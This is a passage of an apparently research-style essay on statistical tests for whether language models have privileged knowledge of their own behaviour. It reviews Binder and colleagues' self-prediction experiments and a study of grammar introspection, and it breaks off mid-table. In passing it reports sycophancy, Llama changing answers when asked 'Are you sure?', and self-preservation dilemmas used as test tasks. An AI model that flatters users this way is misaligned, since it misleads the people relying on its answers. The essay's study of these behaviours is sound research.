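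| Correlation of X₁ and Z | Correlation of X₂ and Z | Weight on *c* | Weight on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.11 | −0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

If Z has no effect on recessions, *c* uses all the relevant information, so *s* gets a weight of zero however similar X₁ and X₂ are. If Z does affect recessions, *s* gets a weight of zero only if Z is unrelated to both X₁ and X₂.

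When X₂ is correlated with Z, the positive weight is easy to understand, because *s* stands in for the missing variable. The third row is stranger, because X₂ is unrelated to Z and still gets a weight of 0.67. Here X₁ tends to be high when Z is low, so the two partly cancel, and a forecaster who sees only X₁ learns to react to it weakly. X₂ moves with X₁ but not with Z. If X₂ is high too, the rise in X₁ is more likely to be of the kind that Z doesn't cancel, and the forecaster should have reacted more strongly. Clements and Harvey confirm this with a linear version of the problem, in which the weight on *s* is

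*b* = −δ₃λ₁/δ₁

where δ₁ and δ₃ are the effects of X₁ and Z on the outcome, and λ₁ is the coefficient on X₁ when one regresses Z on X₁ and X₂. With both effects equal to 1 and the correlations in the third row, λ₁ is −0.5/0.75, so *b* is 0.67. The weight is zero only if *c* omits nothing that matters (δ₃ = 0) or if what it omits is unrelated to X₁.

In a study of self-prediction, Z could be any public feature of the prompt that the cross-predictor has failed to use, such as its length, template or language. The self-prediction could then get a weight of 0.67, even without using Z, although the target model has no privileged information about itself. Researchers can test whether the features they think of predict the cross-predictor's errors. If the errors are larger for one template than another, the cross-predictor is not yet making the best use of public information, and a positive *b*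 is hard to interpret.

Professional forecasters can also leave out obvious information. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters give the probability that output will fall in each of the next few quarters. Clements and Harvey compared the average of these probabilities with a formula whose only input is the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates on US government debt. They re-estimated the formula each quarter using only data that the respondents could have had. For forecasts four quarters ahead, they rejected the hypothesis that the survey average encompassed the formula (*p* = 0.01 with the quadratic score), but not the hypothesis that the formula encompassed the survey average (*p* = 0.75). Anybody could look up the interest rates, but an economist who saw only the two sets of probabilities might have concluded that the formula came from someone with inside knowledge.

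### Two noisy readers

A cross-predictor can use all the information available to it and still use it imprecisely, like the noisy outsider described earlier. *Predictor capacity* is how well a predictor can extract and use the information available to it. In the earlier example the self-prediction had no noise of its own, but a cross-predictor with limited capacity produces a positive *b* even when the self-prediction is noisy too.

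Let *u* be the best prediction of *y* from public information, with variance V. The cross-prediction is *u* plus noise with variance C, and the self-prediction is *u* plus noise with variance S. The two noises are unrelated to each other and to everything else, and the self-prediction contains nothing private. The least-squares weights then satisfy

(V + C)·*k* + V·*b* = V

V·*k* + (V + S)·*b* = V

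Subtracting one equation from the other gives C·*k* = S·*b*, so the less noisy forecast gets the larger weight. Substituting this back gives

*b* = VC / (VC + VS + CS)

This is positive whenever C is positive, meaning whenever the cross-predictor is imperfect. With V = 1 and C = S = 0.5, both weights are 0.4. Adding the self-prediction cuts the mean squared error in estimating *u* from 0.33 to 0.20, even though the self-prediction contains no private information.

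The equal-accuracy test would give the right answer here, because both forecasts have the same expected error. Encompassing tests are sensitive enough to detect faint private signals, but this also makes them respond to any independent interpretation of public information.

A better cross-predictor reduces the false signal but doesn't remove it. If C falls from 0.5 to 0.1, *b* falls from 0.4 to 0.15, and if C falls to 0.01, *b* falls to 0.02. With enough test items, even 0.02 would be significantly different from zero. So a significant *b* is weak evidence by itself, and collecting more test items does not make it stronger.

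Averaging several cross-predictors also helps if they make different mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake they all share. Ten cross-predictors, each with independent noise of 0.5, are equivalent to one with noise of 0.05, which brings *b* down to 0.09. In the recession data, the survey average encompassed four of the five individual respondents whom Clements and Harvey tested at one quarter ahead, and all five at four quarters ahead, so most individual forecasts added nothing to the average. But the group made too little use of the interest-rate gap, and averaging did not correct this. Cross-predictors that start from the same base model and train on the same records may well share mistakes too.

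### When one predictor contains the other

Part of a predictor's noise comes from training on a limited number of examples, and this affects the three regressions differently. In Clements and Harvey's simulations, with twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting the formulas, the test with weights that sum to one rejected a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The test with a weight of one on *c* typically did so 8% or 9% of the time, and the free-weight test stayed close to 5%.

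Comparing predictors is harder when one contains the other. Suppose a researcher trains one classifier to predict the target model's answers from the prompt, and a second to predict them from both the prompt and the self-prediction. These classifiers are *nested*, because the second becomes the first if it ignores the self-prediction. If the self-prediction is useless and both classifiers have unlimited training data, they will make the same forecasts. Every loss differential will then be zero, and so will the standard error, which makes the test statistic zero divided by zero.

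With finite data the ratio exists but no longer follows the normal distribution. In *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, Clark and McCracken (1999) derived its distribution for linear models that are re-estimated as new data arrive. The distribution depends on the number of extra inputs and the number of forecasts per observation in the initial fit. With one extra input and as many forecasts as initial observations, an encompassing test at the 10% level should reject above 0.955, not above the usual 1.282. They also proposed a statistic that divides by the larger model's mean squared error, so its denominator does not shrink to zero. They found evidence that unemployment helps to predict American inflation with the encompassing tests, but not with the equal-accuracy tests.

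Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, explain why equal-accuracy tests tend to miss such effects. The larger model has to estimate the effect of its extra input, and if the true effect is zero, the estimate only adds noise to its forecasts. The larger model should therefore do slightly *worse* when the null hypothesis is true. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors of the small and large models, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their forecasts, then

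*e*₁² − *e*₂² = −2*e*₁(*f*₁ − *f*₂) − (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

The first term on the right averages about zero under the null hypothesis, but the second is never positive. Clark and West remove the second term by adding (*f*₁ − *f*₂)² back to the loss differential before testing. Across 48 sets of simulations, the median rejection rate at the 10% level was below 1% for the unadjusted test and about 8% for the adjusted test. The adjusted differential equals 2*e*₁(*e*₁ − *e*₂), the quantity that an encompassing test examines, so the correction turns a test of equal accuracy into a test of encompassing.

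Another solution is to stop the two sets of errors from cancelling exactly. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) averages the two models' squared errors over stretches of data that only partly overlap. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (Pitarakis, 2023) uses all the data. The encompassing test compares the average of *e*₁² with the average of *e*₁*e*₂, and the paper replaces the second average with the midpoint of two averages from unequal parts of the sample, say the first 40% and the remaining 60%. The statistic then follows the normal distribution. Unlike economic data, test prompts usually have no natural order, so a researcher could split them in many ways and get a different result each time. The researcher would have to fix the split before anyone saw the answers.

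Most studies of self-prediction can avoid these complications because a target model and a separately trained cross-predictor are not nested. Even when a researcher builds nested predictors, training usually ends before testing begins, and Clark and McCracken note that their two *t*-type encompassing statistics follow the normal distribution if the economist estimates the models once and leaves them fixed.

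Diebold (2015) objects to much of this literature in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. He writes that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models, and that economists who want to compare models have simpler and more convincing methods that use the full sample. The same distinction applies to tests for privileged information. A test on 1,000 prompts can show that one set of self-predictions adds information to one set of cross-predictions. But a different random seed or different training examples would have produced a cross-predictor with different mistakes, and the test does not measure how much the result would vary.

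This extra uncertainty can be large when the weights are of interest. West (2000), in *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing*, considered two estimated models that each add information, so neither weight is zero. In West's example, when the models were fitted and tested on separate data, the usual confidence intervals for the weights were always too narrow, and increasingly so as the test set grew relative to the training set. For a language-model study, the most direct remedy is to train the cross-predictor several times and report how much *b* changes.

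### What no test can do

A more flexible test does not get round the capacity problem. The claim that a self-prediction contains nothing private is a claim of *conditional independence*, meaning that *s* and *y* are unrelated once the public information is given. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that no general test of this claim is useful when the public information is continuous. If a test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time in every situation where conditional independence holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time in every situation where conditional independence fails. This holds for yes-or-no outcomes and for any sample size.

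The proof hides the private information inside the public information. If the public information on an item is the number 0.4183 and the self-prediction is 1, the proof changes the public number to 0.41831, adding the self-prediction as the last digit. It does the same for every other item. The new data are almost identical to the old, and if the hidden digit is far enough along, any given test will give the same result on both. But the self-prediction can now be read from the public information, so it contains nothing private and the null hypothesis is true. A valid test must rarely reject on the new data, so it must rarely reject on the old data too.

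The altered number resembles the encrypted message of Xu and colleagues, which contains information that an ordinary reader cannot extract. To rule out such cases, a researcher has to assume something about how difficult the public information is to use, and cannot derive that assumption from any statistic.

The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts, because they are made of discrete tokens, but this helps little in practice. A researcher could in principle compare *s* and *y* among items that share the same public information. However, each prompt is normally unique, and a target model at temperature 0 gives the same answer and the same self-prediction every time it gets the same prompt, so neither *s* nor *y* varies within a group. If the researcher summarises the prompts as lists of continuous numbers, as many prediction methods do, the theorem applies in full.

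Shah and Peters recommend a test whose assumptions are at least easy to judge. The researcher trains one predictor of *y* and another of *s*, both from the public information, multiplies their residuals on each of *n* items, and tests whether the average product is zero. This is Clements and Harvey's calculation with flexible predictors in place of straight-line regressions on *c*. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two predictors' mean squared errors in estimating the true averages of *y* and *s* given the public information shrinks faster than 1/*n*, and some milder conditions hold. A good predictor of one quantity can therefore partly make up for a mediocre predictor of the other.

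For a self-prediction study, this suggests training one model to predict the target's statements about itself and another to predict its behavior. If an outsider can reproduce the self-predictions from the prompt alone, they can contain little private information. But the method still needs at least one outsider that uses the public information well. It also detects only private signals that, on average, move *s* and *y* in the same direction or in opposite directions.

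### The placebo forecast

Limited capacity produces a positive *b* even when nothing is private, so a researcher needs to know how large a *b* it would produce alone. One way to estimate this is to run the same test on a *placebo forecast* *p* from a source that cannot have privileged information, such as a second cross-predictor trained on the same records of the target's behaviour. The researcher regresses *y* on *c* and *s*, then on *c* and *p* using the same items, and compares the weights on *s* and *p*.

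In the example with V = 1 and noise of 0.5 in every forecast, a self-prediction with no private information gets a weight of 0.4, and so does the placebo. If the outcome also has a private component with a variance of 0.5, and the self-prediction contains it, the weight on the self-prediction rises to 0.625 while the placebo's stays at 0.4. Only the difference of 0.225 is evidence of privileged information. If a second outsider's forecast gets as much weight as the self-prediction, the test gives no evidence that the target model has information beyond what another reader of the prompt would have.

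This comparison is fair only if the placebo model uses public information at least as well as the target model. If the self-prediction has noise of only 0.25 and still contains no private information, its weight is 0.57 against the placebo's 0.4, and the gap is due entirely to capacity. Matching the two on accuracy would not solve this, since either private information or greater capacity might make a self-prediction accurate. A better check is to have both models predict a third model's behaviour, about which neither has private information. If the target model still predicts better, the placebo is too weak.

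The forecasts also need to be on the same scale. Halving a forecast's deviations from its average doubles its weight in the regression without changing the information it contains, so a self-prediction that stays too close to its average would look more informative than it is. Recalibrating both forecasts on separate items removes this advantage.

Weights can also mislead if the placebo is too similar to the cross-predictor. Suppose *c* and *p* come from the same base model and share most of their noise, with a covariance of 0.4. The placebo's weight falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.34, but adding the placebo now reduces the error in estimating *u* only from 0.33 to 0.31, whereas an independent placebo would reduce it to 0.20. A self-prediction from a different base model would make more independent mistakes, so it would reduce the error more than this placebo does, even if it contained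 no private information. The researcher should therefore compare improvements in the score as well as weights, and choose a placebo that differs from the cross-predictor about as much as the target model does.

Several placebo forecasts are better than one. Shah and Peters point out that conditional independence becomes testable if one knows how *s* would vary given the public information. The researcher could then generate artificial self-predictions that contain nothing private and check whether the real one adds more than they do. Placebo forecasts from a range of capable outsiders are a rough substitute for these artificial predictions. If the target model were interchangeable with 19 outsiders, it would have a one in 20 chance of getting the largest weight.

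## Language models trained to predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues set the pattern for most later work on self-prediction with experiments released in October 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The four models they used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) are long outdated, but researchers still use the design, in which two models each try to predict both themselves and each other. This design rules out some explanations that the Federal Reserve studies could not. However, the predictors learned from one set of tasks and were tested on another, which creates a problem those studies did not have.

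### Six tasks for training and six for testing

Each *hypothetical question* in Binder and colleagues' study contained a short task, such as naming the next animal after "sheep, lion, cow", and asked for a property of the target's answer. Besides whether the answer was even or odd, the property could be one of its first three characters or words, whether it began with a vowel, whether it was among certain multiple-choice options, or whether it took a particular side of a dilemma, such as the wealth-seeking one.

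The training tasks were completing sentences from Wikipedia, continuing sequences of countries and of colours, dilemmas about wealth and about power, and school science questions. The test tasks were completing sentences from stories, continuing sequences of animals and of English words, dilemmas about short-term rewards and about self-preservation, and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The properties stayed the same, so a predictor trained to give the second character of the target's next country might be tested on the second character of the target's next animal.

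Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) each predictor on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct property of the target's answer. Self-predictors and cross-predictors got the same number and mix of examples. Fine-tuning a model to predict itself slightly changed its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar also found later. Binder and colleagues therefore trained the cross-predictor on answers from the fine-tuned target, the version it would have to predict in the test. This should have given the cross-predictor a slight advantage.

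The baseline was to always guess the target's most common answer, calculated separately for each model, task and property. Before training, the models did about as well as this baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5% and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Part of this improvement came from learning to answer at all, because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as an error.

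### Two predictors and two targets

The main result is a comparison of four accuracies on the unfamiliar tasks:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted itself 16.7 points better than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o predicted itself 12.8 points better than Llama did.

This is an equal-accuracy test on paired items. If a correct prediction has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, the loss differential *d* is 1 when only the self-prediction is right, −1 when only the cross-prediction is right, and 0 otherwise. With Llama as the target, the mean of *d* is 0.167. Its standard error depends on D, the share of items on which exactly one predictor is right:

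SE = √((D − 0.167²) / *n*)

The four accuracies do not determine D. It could be as low as 16.7%, if Llama was right on every item that GPT-4o got right, or as high as 80.3%, if the two were never right together. With 1,000 independent items, the Diebold–Mariano statistic would be about 14 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the gap is far too large to be chance in either case.

The items are not independent, however, since one prompt yields several questions and all the prompts come from six tasks. This matters more for GPT-3.5, which predicted its own answers only 0.8 points better than other models did, with a *p*-value of 0.002. A paired test would need tens of thousands of items to get that *p*-value from so small a gap. Even with that many items, the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-3.5 would have an advantage on a new task, because the sample size for that question is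 closer to the number of tasks.

### What the crossing cancels

GPT-4o and Llama might differ in how well they predict anything, and one might be easier to predict than the other. Suppose that each accuracy is the sum of a general level, the predictor's strength, the target's ease, and a bonus *g* that a model gets only when it predicts itself. The target's ease drops out of each gap, because both predictors face the same target:

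gap for Llama = *g* + (Llama's strength − GPT-4o's strength)

gap for GPT-4o = *g* + (GPT-4o's strength − Llama's strength)

Averaging the two gaps removes the predictors' strengths as well, which leaves

*g* = (16.7 + 12.8) / 2 = 14.75 points

Statisticians call this a predictor-by-target interaction. Half the difference between the gaps, 1.95 points, estimates how much stronger Llama was as a predictor.

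The interaction also changes how GPT-3.5's result can be interpreted. In an appendix, Binder and colleagues compare every model's predictions with every model's behaviour. GPT-3.5 predicted itself with 38% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted GPT-3.5 with 37%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 50% accuracy, but GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4o with only 32%. The interaction is the average of these two gaps, (1 + 18)/2 = 9.5 points. GPT-3.5 may have a sizeable bonus that is hidden by its weakness as a predictor, or it may have almost none while GPT-4o has a bonus of 18 points. If the bonuses can differ, the four accuracies determine only their average.

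The interaction also does not cancel effects that depend on the pairing of predictor and target. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that some critics attribute the whole advantage to this. Anything that handicaps a model only when it predicts a different model will also inflate *g*. For example, the questions addressed the cross-predictor as "you", although the correct answers came from another model. Binder and colleagues tested the effect of this wording by replacing "you" with "another model" when GPT-4o predicted GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

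### More capable outsiders and more examples

A weak cross-predictor can make public information look private. Binder and colleagues reply that GPT-4o is generally more capable than Llama, yet predicts Llama worse than Llama predicts itself. If simple rules explained Llama's behaviour, such as repeating the last item in a sequence, GPT-4o should have learned them too. This is a good reply to the objection that GPT-4o was simply the weaker model. But a model that is better at answering people's questions isn't necessarily better at learning another model's behaviour from examples, and by the estimate above GPT-4o was a slightly weaker predictor than Llama.

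They also varied the number of training examples:

| Training examples | GPT-4o predicting Llama | GPT-4o predicting GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.8% | 34.0% |
| 5,000 | 34.7% | 34.2% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| 20,000 | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| 30,000 | 35.1% | 36.2% |

Accuracy levels off after 10,000 to 20,000 examples, well below the 48.5% and 49.6% that Llama and GPT-4 reach when predicting themselves in this analysis. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

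However, all the examples came from the six training tasks, and the test used six others. After thousands of answers about countries, more of them may not help the cross-predictor with questions about animals, even if a few hundred answers about animals would have helped a great deal. Adding more tasks would have been a better test of whether the cross-predictor lacked data.

The table also shows how much results can vary. With 30,000 examples, GPT-4o predicts Llama with 35.1% accuracy here but 31.8% in the main comparison, and Binder and colleagues do not explain the difference. Using the higher figure reduces the interaction from 14.75 to 13.1 points, which is still large. But the 3.3-point difference between the two accuracies is four times GPT-3.5's whole advantage.

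### Simulating one's own answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by *self-simulation*. Suppose a model is given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. It would first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", using the calculation that normally produces its answer, and then take the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would give a model privileged access, though not introspection in their stronger sense.

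The pattern of errors fits the idea that models predict their answers by simulating themselves. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Most models did no better than the baseline at predicting the length of a reply, the main character's name in a story or the verdict of a film review, perhaps because they could not work out that much text before answering. But later words are also harder for outsiders to predict, so the decline alone does not show that models simulate themselves.

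The predicted probabilities are stronger evidence, because the training examples contained only the target's answer at temperature 0 and didn't show how likely the alternatives were. If a model at temperature 1 answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction for the second character would be "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts. For the second character of Llama's animals, the average difference between predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points without training, 21.3 after cross-prediction training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. For the dilemmas, however, Llama's difference was larger after self-prediction training (25.3) than after cross-prediction training (19.5).

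Models trained to predict another model's answers may also simulate themselves. When GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers, its predictions matched Llama's behaviour on 32% of items and its own behaviour on 42%. When Llama was trained on GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched GPT-4o's behaviour on 37% and its own on 45%. Neither model had been trained on its own answers. The pattern appears in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being easier to predict.

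I think this is some of the best evidence in the study that models draw on their own behaviour when they answer hypothetical questions. It also weakens the comparison with outsiders, because a cross-predictor that largely answers for itself is far from making the best use of the target's records. Its low accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much an outsider could have learned from them.

### Unfamiliar tasks

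*Dataset shift* is a difference between the data a predictor is trained on and the data it is tested on. Binder and colleagues introduced it so that models could not succeed by memorising answers. Both predictors had the same shift, but it may have reduced one's accuracy more than the other's.

Suppose a cross-predictor has learned which countries Llama tends to name. It cannot use this to predict which animals Llama will name, so it gives the answer it would choose itself. The self-predictor can do the same, but its own answer is the correct prediction. If the self-predictor is right 49% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while the cross-predictor is right 45% of the time on familiar tasks and 32% on unfamiliar ones, the gap grows from 4 points on familiar tasks to 17 on unfamiliar ones, although the target's information about itself has not changed.

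The 17 points would still reflect a real ability of the self-predictor to use its own tendencies on a task for which it has no records. But an outsider could have obtained most of the same information from records of the target naming animals. That information would be privileged only relative to outsiders who had never seen the target do that kind of task, which is a much narrower claim than the one in Binder and colleagues' definition.

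To check whether dataset shift explains the advantage, Binder and colleagues tested both predictors on new prompts from the training tasks. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama still predicted themselves significantly better than other models predicted them, so dataset shift cannot be the whole explanation for these three. Their text does not give the size of these gaps, which is needed to judge how much of the 14.75 points comes from the shift.

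On familiar tasks, more capable models predicted GPT-3.5 better than it predicted itself, but on unfamiliar tasks GPT-3.5 had an advantage of 0.8 points. Its accuracy at predicting itself was almost the same in both cases (37.5% and 37.3%), so the other models must have been less accurate on the unfamiliar tasks. Their knowledge of GPT-3.5 may have transferred poorly, or the two sets of tasks might differ in difficulty. A researcher could separate these explanations by rotating the tasks, so that each is familiar in one training run and unfamiliar in another.

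### Predicting a changed model

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to the tasks, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. They then asked GPT-4o to predict its behaviour again on the test prompts where its answer had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour on 35.4% of these prompts and its old behaviour on 21.7%.

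Poor transfer by an outside model cannot explain this result, because the experiment involves only one predictor. If the model had relied on its earlier training, its predictions would have favoured the old behaviour, which that training described. The result suggests that the model's predictions and answers share some internal processes, as they would if the model made its predictions by simulating itself.

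Retraining GPT-4o on Claude's answers gives weaker evidence that an outsider could not have predicted the new behaviour equally well. The training may have shifted GPT-4o's behaviour in a general direction that an outsider could learn. On the dilemmas, GPT-4o predicted its new choice 76% of the time, but if 76% of the changed choices had moved towards caution, always predicting "cautious" would have scored just as well. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they did not test this by training a cross-predictor on records of the old GPT-4o and then on the same 1,000 answers by Claude.

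The results for the other models were mixed. GPT-4 matched its new behaviour on 33.6% of items and its old behaviour on 12.2%. Llama's averages were 30.4% and 19.5%, but on questions about multiple-choice options it predicted its old behaviour more than twice as often as its new. (The ICLR appendix's chart for GPT-3.5 seems to be a mistake. Its numbers repeat those for GPT-3.5 before and after self-prediction training, and for one yes-or-no property the old and new percentages add up to 158%, when they should add up to 100%.)

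*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use randomly chosen labels as the first or second word of its replies to 500 questions. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had not seen in training. This shows that a model can describe behaviour it learned in training. It does not meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, because an outsider could have learned the labels from the training examples, even though it could not have guessed them from the prompts.

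### Does the gap depend on distance from training?

An ordinary equal-accuracy test averages over all items, so it cannot show whether the self-prediction is more accurate only on unfamiliar ones. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test that can show this, with the null hypothesis that nothing known in advance helps predict which of two forecasts will be more accurate.

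In practice, a researcher chooses a few variables known in advance and tests whether they predict the loss differential. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) writes the test as a regression, in which the Diebold–Mariano test is the special case with only a constant. For a study of self-prediction, the regression could be

*d* = φ₀ + φ₁ · distance + error

where distance is 0 for items from the training tasks and 1 for items from other tasks. The coefficient φ₀ is then the self-prediction's advantage on familiar tasks, and φ₁ is the extra advantage on unfamiliar ones. In the imaginary example above, with a gap that grows from 4 points to 17, φ₀ is 0.04 and φ₁ is 0.13.

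An earlier version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003), gives a simple way to calculate the test statistic when the variance of *d* does not depend on the chosen variables. The statistic is *n*R², where R² is the share of the sum of squared *d* values that the regression explains. Under the null hypothesis, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient.

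Suppose a study has 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar items. The self-prediction is 10 points less accurate than the other predictor on the familiar items and 10 points more accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and exactly one of the two is right on 30% of items in each group. The mean of *d* is zero, so the ordinary test finds no difference. The conditional test gives R² = 0.01/0.30 = 0.033 and *n*R² = 33, far above the 5% threshold of 6.0. GPT-3.5's results may show a milder form of this pattern.

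Rejecting the null hypothesis is not in itself evidence of privileged information. In this example, the test rejects the null because the cross-predictor transfers poorly. The important coefficient is φ₀, which must be positive for self-prediction to have an advantage over an outsider that knows the task.

The researcher could also use a finer measure of distance, such as how much each test prompt differs from the most similar training prompt, but must choose it before seeing the results. Giacomini and White warn that the test can miss a pattern if the relevant variable is left out, and that irrelevant variables reduce its power. If distance varies only between tasks, the standard errors must again allow for the small number of tasks.

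Zhu and Timmermann (2020) argue in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the null hypothesis is almost never true in its full form. With squared errors, it requires the expected outcome to lie exactly halfway between the two forecasts. For predictions of "even" or "odd", this means that whenever the two predictors disagree, each has exactly a 50% chance of being right, whatever the prompt. They also show that the test can reject far too often when economists re-estimate their models on a moving window of data, with false-positive rates above 50% in the worst simulations. Predictors that stay fixed during a test on unrelated prompts avoid this problem, but the null hypothesis is still almost never true for them, which is another reason to look at φ₀ rather than at whether the test rejects.

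Noise in the outcome is less of a problem. According to *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021), replacing the true outcome with a noisy measure that is right on average doesn't change the expected difference between two predictors' losses, for a class of loss functions. Squared error is in this class because the noise adds the same amount to both losses on average. A researcher can therefore test predicted probabilities at temperature 1 by computing their squared error against a single sampled answer per prompt.

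### What the accuracies leave out

In one experiment in their October 2024 preprint, Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Changing an answer in this way is a form of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. The ICLR version omits this comparison.

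An equal-accuracy test gives no support for privileged information here. An encompassing test might, but the two accuracies are not enough to run it. Suppose that Llama changes its answer on half the items and that each predictor makes equally many errors in both directions. The same accuracies are then compatible with very different weights in the encompassing regression:

| | Both right | Only Llama right | Only GPT-4o right | Both wrong | Weight on GPT-4o | Weight on Llama |
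|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overlap | 74.5% | 0% | 2% | 23.5% | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| Unrelated errors | 57% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 6% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| No shared errors | 51% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.48 |

If the two models' errors overlap as much as possible, GPT-4o is right on every item that Llama gets right, and Llama's predictions add nothing useful. The two predictions should get almost equal weight if the models share no errors, and they are then correct whenever they agree.

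To find out which case applies, a researcher needs the outcome and both predictions for every item. Predicted probabilities would be better than single answers, especially for a property with many possible values, such as the second character. They would also allow the mixture test described earlier.

Even a weight of 0.38 would mean little without a placebo forecast for comparison. Binder and colleagues trained both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to predict Llama, so their main experiments already include one. A researcher could use GPT-4o as the cross-predictor and compare the weight on Llama's self-predictions with the weight on GPT-3.5's predictions. GPT-3.5 is probably too weak for a fair comparison, though, and a more capable model trained on the same records would be a better placebo.

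## Grammar judgments compared across near-identical models

In the crossed design of Binder and colleagues, a model still has an advantage in predicting itself simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove this advantage by measuring how similar each pair of models is. They found no evidence that a model predicts itself better than this similarity would suggest.

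Much of the resemblance between models comes from training on the same text, which gives them many of the same habits and mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on a second set of questions, errors overlapped more when two models shared a developer or architecture, and when both were accurate. An outside model can therefore use its own habits to learn a good deal about a target model.

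### Two measures of one preference

A language model gives every sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Song and colleagues used this to measure which of two sentences a model prefers, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The *direct score* is

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

and it is positive if the model is more likely to write the first sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better, labelled the options 1 and 2, and compared the log probabilities of those two answers. They then swapped the order of the sentences and averaged the results, because models can favour an option for its position. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already compared the two kinds of measurement and found that the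 prompted answers were generally the poorer guide to what a model knows about language.

Here the forecast is model A's answer and the outcome is model B's direct score. When A and B are the same model, the forecast is a self-prediction. None of the models had extra training for the task.

However, only three of the eight wordings in the grammar experiment asked what the model itself would produce. The other five asked about English, and even a model with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities would have no reason to report them when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. The main analysis averages over all eight wordings, so its null result is partly based on questions that did not ask for a self-prediction.

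### Twenty-one models and five sets of items

The 21 open models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (weights) and came from the OLMo, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Some comparisons paired a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. The closest pairs were OLMo models that differed only in random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

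Song and colleagues began with 1,048 sentence pairs from a standard test set and from examples in a linguistics journal. They kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. On easy pairs, one model's answers match another's probabilities simply because both models are right. Among the OLMo models, the average correlation between one model's answers and another's direct probability scores was 0.36 on all the pairs and 0.14 on the 294.

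A second experiment used four sets of 1,000 items, each with the beginning of a text and two possible next words. One set came from Wikipedia and another from news articles published after the models' training data ended. The third used nonsense sentences, and the fourth used random strings of words. Items in the last two sets had no correct answer, so the models were less likely to agree, which made it easier to detect any knowledge a model had of its own preferences.

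The models chose the better sentence well above chance by both measures, so they evidently understood the questions. But their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own direct scores never exceeded about 0.25, so the answers explained at most about 6% of the variation in the scores.

### The regression across pairs

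Song and colleagues computed the correlation between A's answers and B's direct scores for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. They then regressed these correlations on similarity and on the type of pair:

corr(A's answers, B's scores) = *a* + β · similarity(A, B) + type of pair + error

Similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct scores, so it does not depend on the prompts. Self pairs are the baseline for pair type. If models had privileged access, the other pair types should have negative coefficients, because their correlations would be lower than similarity alone predicts.

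| | Grammar | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random words |
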